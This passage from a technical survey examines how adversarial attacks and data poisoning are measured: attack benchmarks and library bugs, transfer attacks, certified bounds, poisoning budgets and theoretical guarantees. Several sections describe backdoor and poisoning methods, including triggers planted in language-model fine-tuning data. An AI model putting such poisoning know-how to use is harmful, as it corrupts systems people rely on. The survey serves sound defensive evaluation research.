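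Each attack was limited to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together, and kept the settings its programmers had chosen. The benchmark wraps the model in a layer of code that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, this layer returns correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no further information from the model. The layer also records the best altered image, so the result doesn't suffer if an attack returns its last image instead.

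To compare the two forms of attack, the benchmark converts fixed-budget attacks into searches for the smallest successful change. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until the smallest successful budget lies between two tested values, then narrows that range. Ten runs share the limit of 2,000 passes, so each run gets about 100 steps. The smallest successful changes for all the images then give the accuracy under that attack at every budget, since accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than $\epsilon$.

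The benchmark scores an attack by the area under this curve of accuracy against budget. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner and leaves a smaller area. Call the area $A_i$ for attack $i$. The reference area $A_*$ comes from taking, for each image, the smallest change that any attack in the benchmark found. Let $\rho$ be the model's accuracy without an attack and $\epsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. The attack's *local optimality* on that model is

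$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ leaves accuracy at $\rho$ over that whole range, so $A_i = \rho\,\epsilon_0$ and the score is 0. An attack that matches the best known change on every image scores 1, or 100%. An attack's *global optimality* is its average score over several models.

The score compares each attack with the best attack found, which may be far from the true optimum. Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_0 = 2$, so that $\rho\,\epsilon_0 = 1.8$. With $A_i = 0.9$ and $A_* = 0.6$, the attack scores $0.9/1.2$, or 75%. If a better attack is then added that lowers $A_*$ to 0.3 and leaves $\epsilon_0$ unchanged, the first attack's score drops to $0.9/1.5$, or 60%, although its code hasn't changed. The score measures only how far an attack falls short of the best known attack, so its distance from the optimum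 remains unknown. All 20 attacks in the benchmark use gradients, so on a model that masks gradients they may all miss the same small changes, and an attack that scores near 100% could still be far from the optimum.

### How much the code changed the result

The table gives local optimality on the five CIFAR-10 models, rounded to the nearest per cent. ART and Foolbox are public attack libraries, FMN is a minimum-norm attack, and BIM is an early relative of projected gradient descent. In every cell, the attack eventually fooled the model on at least 92% of images, including those it already misclassified, so the differences come mostly from the size of the changes the attacks needed.

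| Attack and code | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Masked gradients | Adversarial training with extra augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD ($\ell_1$), original | 96 | 83 | 89 | 91 | 97 |
| APGD ($\ell_1$), ART | 12 | 33 | 42 | 37 | 3 |
| FMN ($\ell_2$), original | 98 | 75 | 94 | 84 | 96 |
| FMN ($\ell_2$), Foolbox | 66 | 35 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| BIM ($\ell_2$), Foolbox | 97 | 72 | 95 | 82 | 95 |
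| BIM ($\ell_2$), ART | 34 | 14 | 1 | 40 | 24 |
| FAB ($\ell_2$), original | 97 | 84 | 97 | 1 | 94 |

APGD averages 90.9% in its inventors' code and 26% in ART. Anyone who tested a defence with the ART version would have reported much more robustness than the original code leaves standing. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary without new experiments, put such gaps down to details such as the choice of loss and the number of restarts. (The summary credits the 90.9% to another library, AdvLib, but the model-by-model results fit the original code and give AdvLib about 81%.)

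The quality of attack implementations varies within each library, so choosing a reputable library doesn't solve the problem. Foolbox has the better BIM in the table but the worse FMN. Its FMN matches the original to the percentage point for budgets in $\ell_1$ and falls behind only in $\ell_2$.

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors in the code they tested. The 2025 summary mentions crashes caused by faulty initialisation and by wrongly indexed labels. Other failures don't cause a crash. When the benchmark ran the TorchAttacks library's $\ell_\infty$ version of APGD on batches of 128 images, the attack made one forward pass and no backward passes on at least three of the models, so it can't have searched at all. With one image at a time, the same code shared first place among the $\ell_\infty$ attacks, at 98.5%. The cause is probably that the benchmark needs a different budget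 for each image, which the summary notes some implementations don't allow. If so, someone testing a whole batch at one fixed budget might never see the problem.

That case also shows a fault in the published scores. A run without a search should score 0 by the definition above, but the tables list between 56% and 62% for it. This makes scores hard to interpret for implementations with very low success rates, so the table above omits those scores.

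The last row shows how a defence can change which attack scores well. FAB scored at least 84% on four models but 1% on the fifth, where AdvLib's APGD scored 96%. The fifth model uses a defence called *k-winners-take-all*, in which each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values survive, so the output can change abruptly, and the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the output a short distance away. FAB uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest wrong label, so its estimate is useless here. FAB still fooled the model on 93.6% of images, but with changes far larger than necessary.

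An evaluator who picked FAB for its record on the undefended model would thus have mistaken a failed search for robustness in k-winners-take-all. In terms of the shortfall identity, the defence raised $S$ much more than it lowered $W$. It was also one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

The 2025 summary lists σ-zero (for $\ell_0$ budgets), DDN, PDPGD and APGD as attacks that did well nearly everywhere, but even these did poorly in some cases. PDPGD, for instance, scored 28% on the undefended model under $\ell_0$.

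The choice of attack matters less when strong attacks agree. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list error rates for two white-box attacks, A³ and ACG, on twelve adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and the two rates differ by less than one percentage point on every network. This agreement makes it unlikely that careless code distorted either result much, although both attacks follow gradients and could fail in the same cases.

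### Attacks that carry over to another model

An attacker who can't compute the victim's gradients can train a substitute model, called a *surrogate*, alter images to fool it, and submit those images to the victim. Masking the victim's gradients doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never uses them.

Evaluators can also compare a white-box attack with a transfer attack on the same model and within the same budget. If the transfer attack does more damage, the white-box search has failed to find stronger adversarial examples that exist within the budget, and masked gradients are a likely reason.

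Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort an attacker's knowledge into four kinds: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best transfer attack in their review, AEG, had an average success rate of 92.6%, compared with 99.96% for the best white-box attack. AEG's attacker knew only a set of possible architectures for the victim model, but had its training data, loss and optimiser. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than previously thought if the attacker has this extra information.

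The reviewers single out the training data as critical. Their main evidence is that an attack called BIA succeeded on only 47.2% of images when its surrogate had trained on other data. But BIA is a different method from AEG and was tested on a custom network, so elsewhere in the paper the reviewers call this result unreliable. No study in this comparison tested one attack while varying only the training data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

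Knowledge alone doesn't determine the outcome in any case. On undefended ImageNet classifiers, three transfer attacks used the same information and averaged 72%, 80% and 93%. The gap between victims also depended on the attack. The weakest of the three, LGV, succeeded on 90% of images against a ResNet-152 and 45% against an Inception-v3, while BIA, this time with access to the victim's training data, managed 94% and 86%. Inception-v3 looks far more robust than ResNet-152 under LGV and only slightly more robust under BIA, much as the small network in Chen and colleagues' poisoning experiment looked robust until the attack improved. (BIA could change each pixel by 10 brightness steps. The review found no figure for LGV, so its limit may have been lower.)

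Transfer works less well against hardened models. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 21.6% of AEG's images, but it already mislabelled 12.9% of unaltered images, so the attack added less than nine percentage points. Four networks adversarially trained in another way, on attacked images from other models, had error rates between 41% and 52%. The reviewers average all five and find that AEG did about as well on defended models as white-box attacks. But the white-box averages come from a different set of networks, so the comparison doesn't show that transfer comes close to white-box attacks on any one defended model.

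Most of the transfer attacks in the review trained their surrogates with the victim's own training procedure, usually without stating this assumption. A 93% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who knows a great deal, even if the paper calls the setting black-box. An attacker who can query the victim may need to know much less. On undefended ImageNet models, the MASSA attack used only the predicted labels and succeeded on more than 99% of images, although it measured its changes in $\ell_2$, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

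None of the 83 papers the reviewers gathered gave the attacker any knowledge of the defence, and only five sets of results in the final comparison involved defended models.

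## Comparing attacks and defences without bounds on both sides

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Telling which of two defences leaves the model with higher robust accuracy usually requires both bounds.

### When one defence beats another

Suppose two defences are tested on the same images with the same attack budget. Defence A keeps 60% accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried, and its certificate guarantees 35%. For defence B, the figures are 50% and 45%. A's robust accuracy is therefore between 35% and 60%, and B's is between 45% and 50%.

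A scores 10 points higher than B under the attack, but the true difference could be anything from $35-50=-15$ to $60-45=+15$ points, so these figures don't show which defence is more robust.

Now suppose someone finds a better proof for A and certifies 52%. The model is the same as before, but A's robust accuracy is now at least 52% and B's is at most 50%, so A is more robust. In general, write $R$ for robust accuracy, $L$ for certified accuracy and $U$ for accuracy under the best known attack. Then

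$$L_A > U_B \;\Rightarrow\; R_A > R_B,$$

because $R_A \ge L_A > U_B \ge R_B$. Only the winner's certificate and the loser's accuracy under attack matter. If the two intervals overlap, the order is open.

In the original example, a stronger attack on A could have settled the comparison in B's favour by pushing A below B's lower bound of 45%. Stronger attacks on B could never have settled it in A's favour, because they couldn't push B below A's lower bound of 35%. A defence without a certificate has $L=0$, so this rule can never place it above a rival. Surviving a competent adaptive attack is still evidence of robustness, but it doesn't give a lower bound.

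Comparisons are harder still between different kinds of defence, such as a classifier that labels every image and a detector that may reject suspicious ones. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows how to turn a robust detector into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large. Suppose a detector accepts an original image and labels it correctly, and never accepts a wrongly labelled version within distance $\epsilon$. If an attacker alters the image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the defender can search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for something the detector accepts, and use that label. The search will find at least the original, and anything else it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the label is correct. However, the search may be impossibly slow.

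The results claimed for most of the detectors in that comparison would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. The evaluators' attacks were probably too weak. Certified results showed no such discrepancy, with a classifier reaching 39% on CIFAR-10 and a detector reaching 37% against changes twice as large.

### Averages and the choice of target

Ranking two attacks on the same model doesn't require a certificate. The worst-case damage is the same for both, so the attack that does more damage is closer to the worst case. But an average success rate can hide large differences between targets.

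Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 78.94% for gradient matching over 900 pairs of a plane photograph and a wrong class, with eight networks per pair. The attack succeeded on all eight networks for 58.67% of pairs and on three or fewer for 17.44%. Chance can't explain this spread. If every pair had a true success rate of 78.94%, the attack would succeed on all eight networks for about 15% of pairs and on three or fewer for about 1%.

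Xu and colleagues propose four ways to predict how hard a target is to poison without attacking it. To compute *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA), they train the network many times on clean data and check its label for the target after every training pass. EPA is the share of these checks, across all runs, in which the label is correct. A high EPA should mean that the target is hard to poison. The *dominant prediction score* counts the network's most frequent label instead of the correct one, so it also works when the true label is unknown.

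*Poisoning distance* takes the attacker's chosen wrong class $y_p$ into account. It starts from clean weights $w_c$ and uses the gradient $g$ of the loss that the target $x_t$ would have if its label were $y_p$:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}.$$

This is the smallest single step along that gradient that makes the network give the wrong label. The *budget bound* $\tau$ estimates how much poison is needed to keep training at the new weights. Training settles where the pulls of clean and poisoned data cancel, and each poisoned example has a limited pull, so poison must make up at least a share $\tau$ of the data. The bound applies to only one set of weights, so it is not a certificate for the target, which other weights might mislabel with less poison.

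EPA separated the extremes well. Gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest EPA and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. Clean networks already mislabel some low-EPA images, which may inflate the second figure. But the gap also appeared in a transfer-learning test limited to images that every clean network ended up labelling correctly, where Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of low-EPA targets and 49.8% of high-EPA ones. Extra poison didn't remove the difference. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 70% of the time on ten easy targets. On ten hard ones, it needed 1.5% to do as well, and poisoning up to 5% never raised its success rate above 77.5%.

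The measures work less well away from the extremes. On 200 randomly chosen images from one class, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching, although it was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, the low-EPA images were the hardest to poison with gradient matching, the reverse of the prediction. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few examples per class to learn stable predictions. The class-specific measures also made mistakes. For horses, both $\delta$ and $\tau$ rated the easiest wrong class to induce as harder than the hardest one.

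The defender's worst case is the easiest target, because worst-case damage is a maximum over everything the attacker may choose. Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report success on the hardest targets, because security is about the worst case, but those targets are the worst case for the attacker. An attacker who doesn't care which plane is mislabelled can pick from the 528 pairs for which the attack succeeded every time. A defence that protected only the other 372 pairs would lower the average success rate but make no difference to this attacker.

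Success on hard targets measures an attack's reach, which matters to an attacker who can't choose the target, such as someone who needs a system to miss their own car. But it isn't always the best way to tell attacks apart. On a VGG-13 network, with one choice of wrong class, gradient matching succeeded 9% of the time on the hardest targets and Bullseye Polytope 0%. On targets of middling difficulty, they succeeded 97% and 3% of the time. Reporting the whole distribution would both measure reach and help distinguish attacks. Xu and colleagues separately advise defenders to protect the lowest-EPA images first, which fits the defender's worst case.

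### What one per cent of poison means

Two success rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Differences in attack budgets can cause the same problem. For example, the inventors of the convex polytope attack strictly limited its pixel changes, but compared it with a version of feature collision that only penalised large ones.

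Poisoning budgets are usually percentages, which may not be comparable across training sets of different sizes. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | 500 images | 2,500 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46 | 67 | 72 | 72 | 78 |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 98 | 82 | 55 | 26 |
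| Clean-label backdoor | 6 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 92 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26 | 43 | 55 | 59 | 53 |

Convex polytope beats feature collision by 54 points on the smallest training set and loses by 52 on the largest, so a paper that compared them "at 1% poison" could have reported either result. Each attack kept its own original set-up here, so the rows don't compare the attacks on equal terms. But training set size also mattered when all four attacks shared one set-up. Between 2,500 and 50,000 images, convex polytope fell from 33% to 4%, while feature collision fell only from 22% to 18%.

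Giving the number of poisoned examples instead of the percentage doesn't solve the problem. Souly and colleagues found that the number largely determined whether their backdoors worked, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the percentage mattered instead for a different attack, on fine-tuning data for language models. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. The results also depended on the prompts in the poisoned examples. Models trained on 5,000 poisoned examples produced the mentions the attacker wanted more than half the time if those prompts were very open-ended, but less than a fifth of the time if they were moderately open-ended.

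Adding clean data can make a fixed set of poisoned examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%, although it reduced the poisoned share from 20% to about 4%.

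In the original data, every 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label 7, so the classifier could link the label to either the digit or the patch. The clean images showed the same digits without the patch or the label 7, which ruled out the digit. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the attack's success rate to 6.2%, so the clean images helped the attacker only because they separated the patch from the digit.

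Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model. They trained it on 5,000 number sequences that a German-speaking copy of the model had written in reply to a user called Michael. Fine-tuning on these alone produced no German answers, but adding 100,000 ordinary sequences made the model answer Michael in German 72% of the time. They explain this with a simple regression, in which the share of the trait that carries over is

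$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the original model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and $q=1$, adding the 100,000 clean examples raises the share from 3% to 76%. The formula doesn't cover their findings that enough poison can work without clean data and that more clean data weakens the effect again at very low poisoned fractions. Apart from the digit classifier, their evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models.

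A budget therefore needs both numbers and a description of the clean data. It should also specify how the poison is spread across classes. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' transfer-learning benchmark, 25 poisoned images make up 1% of the training set but 10% of their class, which is a large share for one attacker to control. When the researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the most frequent source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

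### How many trials a ranking needs

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the standard error of its measured success rate over $N$ independent trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At $p=0.5$, this is 9.1 percentage points for 30 trials and 5.0 for 100. The original feature collision experiments used 30 trials each, and the convex polytope experiments used 50. Both reused the same trained models in every trial, so their error bars don't include variation between models. The hidden-trigger backdoor was tested in only ten trials on CIFAR-10, which gives a standard error of up to 15.8 points.

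The difference between two attacks' rates has a standard error about 1.4 times that of a single rate, because both rates are uncertain. When both rates are near 50%, the difference has to exceed about 25 points with 30 trials per attack, or 14 points with 100, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 770 trials per attack. At up to an hour and 40 minutes per training run, the trials for both attacks could take one machine about 107 days.

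Schwarzschild and colleagues say that the attacks in their benchmark are "not easily ranked", because the strongest in one setting may not be the strongest in another. Convex polytope beat feature collision by 33% to 22% on CIFAR-10 and lost by 14% to 49% on TinyImageNet. The second difference is nearly six standard errors and the first is less than two, so the ranking may not really have reversed. (The benchmark gives every attack the same random targets, which may make the differences more precise than this calculation suggests.)

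Evasion tests have less of this problem because they need no retraining. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. But sampling still affects the interval rule. If defence A's 52% and defence B's 50% come from 1,000 images, A is certainly more robust on those images, but as an estimate for new images, its two-point lead has a standard error of about 2.2 points if we treat the two rates as independent.

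Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned about measurements that are wrong in a consistent direction, which more trials don't correct. Tests of chatbots, for example, may determine whether an attack succeeded with a program that only looks for certain words.

### One success against all possible attacks

Attackers and defenders also make different kinds of claims. An attacker claims that some change within the budget causes an error, while a defender claims that no such change exists. A single example of such a change is enough to prove the attacker's claim and refute the defender's.

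Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that this penalises work on defences. An attack paper can be published for breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks on many models without making the models less useful. As evidence, Zhang counts 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security.

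That count depends heavily on the choice of reviews. Before Zhang removes duplicates, the ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out one review of certified robustness raises it to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that the figures reflect how reviews present the field and don't directly measure its output.

Attacks and defences are held to different standards, and much of the difference follows from what each side claims. Accepting a defence on weaker evidence wouldn't make its universal claim true. A designer who can't prove that claim can make a narrower one, for example that the defence withstood a named set of attacks with a stated amount of computation. The narrower claim is as easy to establish as an attack result, but less useful to someone who expects new attacks.

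Zhang's complaint is stronger when attack papers also make general claims. One success is enough to show that a network can be fooled, but a few trials under favourable conditions don't show that an attack threatens deployed systems or is better than earlier ones. Zhang mentions attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's gradients, which often work best when each training step uses a single example. Reviewers could demand broader evidence for general claims about attacks without relaxing the standard for defences.

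### What benchmarks can and cannot repair

A shared benchmark removes many accidental differences between experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues fix the data, the number of poisoned images, the pixel limit and the networks, and they draw the targets at random using a published seed. In their transfer-learning tests, the victim's feature extractor never trains on the data that the attacker poisons. Similarly, AttackBench gives every evasion attack the same number of passes through the model.

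Benchmark designers still have to choose a training-set size and a way of selecting targets, and either choice can change which attack ranks first. A benchmark that only runs attacks gives no lower bound on robust accuracy, no matter how many attacks it includes. It would rank defence A above defence B in the opening example, and that ranking would last until someone found a better attack on A.

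## Worst-case, problem-dependent and expected-corruption guarantees

Proofs can bound the damage from untried attacks, but a bound of 10% error means something different for each type of guarantee. A worst-case guarantee holds for every data set and every attack within a budget. A problem-dependent guarantee may hold only for data whose classes lie far apart. An expected-corruption guarantee bounds only the average damage when the amount of poison is random.

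### What each guarantee covers

For poisoning, a *problem* is a distribution $P$ over clean labelled examples. The learner draws $n$ examples, an attacker $A$ corrupts $N$ of them, and the learner trains on the result. The trained model's error on fresh clean data, $\mathrm{err}$, varies from run to run because the sample is random and both the attacker and the learner may make random choices.

A *worst-case guarantee* covers every problem in a class $\mathcal{P}$ and every attack within a budget of $k$ examples:

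$$\text{for all } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ and all } A \text{ with } N \le k: \quad \Pr\big[\mathrm{err} \le B(n,k)\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The attacker may look at the whole sample before choosing what to corrupt. The small failure probability $\delta$ covers only unlucky samples and unlucky random choices by the learner, not clever attacks. Since the whole class shares the same $B$, the hardest problem in the class determines how large $B$ must be.

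A *problem-dependent guarantee* replaces $B(n,k)$ with $B(n,k,\Delta(P))$, where $\Delta(P)$ describes properties of the problem, such as the margin between its classes. It still covers every attack within the budget, but an easy problem gets a smaller bound than a hard one.

An *expected-corruption guarantee* limits only the average amount of corruption:

$$\text{for all } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ and all } A \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[N] \le \mu: \quad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}] \le B(n,\mu).$$

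Both averages are taken over the data and the random choices of the attacker and the learner. The attacker may corrupt far more than $\mu$ examples in some runs if it corrupts fewer in others.

Someone who must choose a training method before seeing any data needs the worst-case form. The problem-dependent form helps someone who already knows what the data look like, and the expected-corruption form suits someone who trains many models and cares about their average error. A single theorem can also combine them, for instance by bounding the average error in terms of both the class margin and the mean corruption. (Regret bounds for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards, come in the same forms.)

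Attack papers use "worst-case" differently. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports a "worst-case availability attack", meaning one that makes a network useless. The attacker sees the network's current weights and adds freshly made poison to every training batch. With 1% poison and ordinary SGD, training broke down in three of four runs on CIFAR-10. The paper also calls these unusually strong powers a "worst-case threat model", which it concedes is impractical for now.

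Neither use refers to an upper bound. The collapse Bouaziz and colleagues observed is only a lower bound on worst-case damage. Their attack slowed training with the Adam optimiser but didn't make it collapse, so the worst case for Adam is unknown.

### Why some data sets resist poisoning

The damage from poisoning can depend far more on the learning problem than on the choice of attack. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear support vector machines, adding 3% poison to each of seven data sets. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one data set, but the damage from the best attack ranged from 2.4 to 33.1 percentage points across data sets.

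| Data set | Clean error (%) | Increase from poisoning (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
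| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data using the clean classifier's scores. A linear classifier gives each example a score and puts the boundary where the score is zero. *Separation* is the distance between the two classes' average scores, *spread* is the standard deviation of scores within a class, and *region size* is the range of scores the attacker's examples can have.

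A short argument explains why these quantities should matter. Let $h_c$ be the classifier trained on clean data and $h_p$ the one trained with a fraction $\epsilon$ of poison added. Write $L_c$ and $L_p$ for the average training loss on clean and poisoned examples. The argument uses a loss that is never smaller than the error rate, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines. Then

$$\mathrm{err}(h_p) \;\le\; L_c(h_p) + \epsilon L_p(h_p) \;\le\; L_c(h_c) + \epsilon L_p(h_c) \;\le\; L_c(h_c) + \epsilon\,\ell(\text{region size}).$$

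The middle step holds because $h_p$ minimizes the total loss in training, so $h_c$ can't have a lower total. In the last step, $\ell(\text{region size})$ is the loss on an example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary by the full size of the region, which for the hinge loss is one plus the region size. If the clean loss is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.03, the bound on the error is 14% for a region of size 2 and 68% for a region of size 20. Compact, well-separated classes reduce the first term of the bound, and a small region reduces the second.

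For a very simple problem, Suya and colleagues calculated the exact worst case. The two classes are bell curves of equal width on a line, and the classifier chooses a cut-off point and which side to call positive. The most damaging poison consists of mislabeled points at the two ends of the permitted range. This poison can only shift the cut-off if the range is short, but if the range is long enough, it makes the classifier swap which side it calls positive. With class averages four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3%, and a swap raises it to 97.7%.

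On real data, the two ratios clearly distinguish the Enron emails from the digits, but they don't rank the data sets precisely. Adult has the highest value on both ratios, yet it lost slightly more accuracy than two of the digit pairs did. With logistic regression instead of a support vector machine, Adult's separation-to-spread ratio was lower than Dogfish's (4.62 against 5.03), yet its error rose by only 2.5 points, against 6.8 for Dogfish. Adult's ratios were computed only on test examples that the clean classifier labelled correctly, because ratios from the full test set didn't track its error increase.

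Changing the ratios gave mixed results. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from different neural networks, better features raised both ratios and lowered the damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. On Enron, a defence that removed outlying points raised separation relative to region size from 0.01 to 0.11, but attacks still increased the error by 25.6 points. The researchers claim only a correlation and say that the ratios can't predict the size of the increase in error. But the ratios do make it much less likely that the digits look robust merely because the attacks were weak.

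### The poison needed to reach chosen weights

A bound can also rule out one particular outcome and leave others open. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much poison an attacker needs to make training end at chosen weights $w$. Training can only settle at $w$ if the pulls of clean and poisoned examples cancel there, the idea behind Xu and colleagues' budget bound as well. If $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the average gradients at $w$ on clean and poisoned data, and $\epsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples per clean one, this means that

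$$g_c + \epsilon\, g_p = 0, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \langle w, g_c\rangle = -\epsilon\,\langle w, g_p\rangle.$$

In two-class logistic regression, an example with score $t$ (positive if the model labels it correctly) contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$ to $\langle w, g_p\rangle$. This is never below about −0.278, wherever the attacker places the example. The attacker therefore needs

$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \tau(w) = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g_c\rangle}{0.278},\, 0\right\}.$$

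The quantity $\langle w, g_c\rangle$ is the rate at which the loss on clean data rises when all the weights are scaled up by the same factor. If it is 0.139, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a single extreme example can have unlimited influence on the fit.

To reach the chosen weights in a neural network, an attacker must exceed the threshold, but that may not be enough. Restricting the attacker's examples, for instance to valid images, can only make those weights harder to reach.

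The threshold holds for every possible set of poisoned examples, but only for one $w$. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues chose weights for a ten-class logistic regression that would lower its accuracy by 71 points. They report a threshold of 1.15, which means more poison than clean data. They calculated it with the two-class formula because that predicted their results better; the threshold they proved for ten classes is about 0.29. Their attack still lowered accuracy by 23 points with $\epsilon = 0.03$ and by 64 points with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Both values are below either threshold, so training can't have reached the chosen weights, but it ended at other weights that also made the model much less accurate.

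A guarantee against all attacks would require the smallest threshold over every set of harmful weights, which the researchers acknowledge may be infeasible to compute. A high threshold for one harmful model does not imply that attacks will do little damage. Earlier attack results were no better a guide to the possible damage, since an earlier attack with the same 3% of poison had lowered this classifier's accuracy by less than 3 points.

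### When only the average is known

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and the attacker corrupts each one independently with probability 1%. The mean number of corrupted examples is 100, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$. If a defence tolerates up to 100 corrupted examples, the attacker exceeds that limit in 47% of runs. If it tolerates up to 130, the attacker exceeds the limit in 0.16% of runs, or about one in 600.

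Now suppose that all the data sit on one server, which the attacker controls with probability 1%, so either all 10,000 examples are corrupt or none are. The expected number of corrupt examples is again 100, but a guarantee that tolerates 130 is no better than one that tolerates none. Both hold in 99% of runs, and only a guarantee that tolerates all 10,000 would cover the other 1%.

Many real data sets would fall between these cases. If 100 websites supply 100 examples each and the attacker takes over each site independently with probability 1%, the mean number of corrupted examples is still 100, but they come in blocks of 100.

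| Pattern of corruption, mean 100 | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 100 | Chance of more than 130 | Tolerance that holds in at least 99.9% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each example independently | 10 | 47% | 0.16% | 132 |
| 100 blocks of 100 | 99 | 26% | 26% | 500 |
| All or nothing | 995 | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |

If the mean is all we know, the best general tool is Markov's inequality:

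$$\Pr[N \ge a] \le \frac{\mu}{a}.$$

Markov's inequality holds because runs with at least $a$ corrupted examples contribute at least $a \cdot \Pr[N \ge a]$ to the mean. With a mean of 100 and a tolerance of 130, the failure probability is at most $100/131$, or 76%. An attacker can reach this limit by corrupting 131 examples with probability $100/131$ and none otherwise, so no better bound follows from the mean alone. To lower the bound to 1%, the defence would have to tolerate corruption of 9,999 of the 10,000 examples.

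Extra assumptions about the tail (the probability of amounts far above the mean) can improve the bound substantially. Knowing that the standard deviation is about 10 reduces the bound from 76% to 9% by Cantelli's inequality, and knowing that the corruptions are independent reduces it to 1.6% by a Chernoff bound. The true probability is 0.16%. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independence but gives 83%, which is worse than Markov's 76%, because it doesn't account for how rare corruption is.

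If the error never exceeds $B_0 + cN$, where $N$ is the number of corrupted examples, the average error never exceeds $B_0 + c\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, whatever the pattern of corruption. A worst-case guarantee of this form therefore gives an expected-corruption guarantee that depends only on the mean of $N$. The error in a single run can still be far above the average. If each corrupted example adds at most 0.005 points of error, the average increase is at most half a point in all three patterns. With independent corruption, the increase will be close to half a point or less in nearly every run, but the all-or-nothing attacker may add 50 points in one run out of a hundred.

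An attacker with an average budget can also decide how much to tamper after seeing the data. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes a tampering budget, which limits the changes to every training set, from an average tampering budget, which limits them only in expectation. In its analysis of average budgets, the attacker changes nothing in training sets that already lead to a bad model, which leaves more of the budget for those that need many changes.

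### Standard models of contamination

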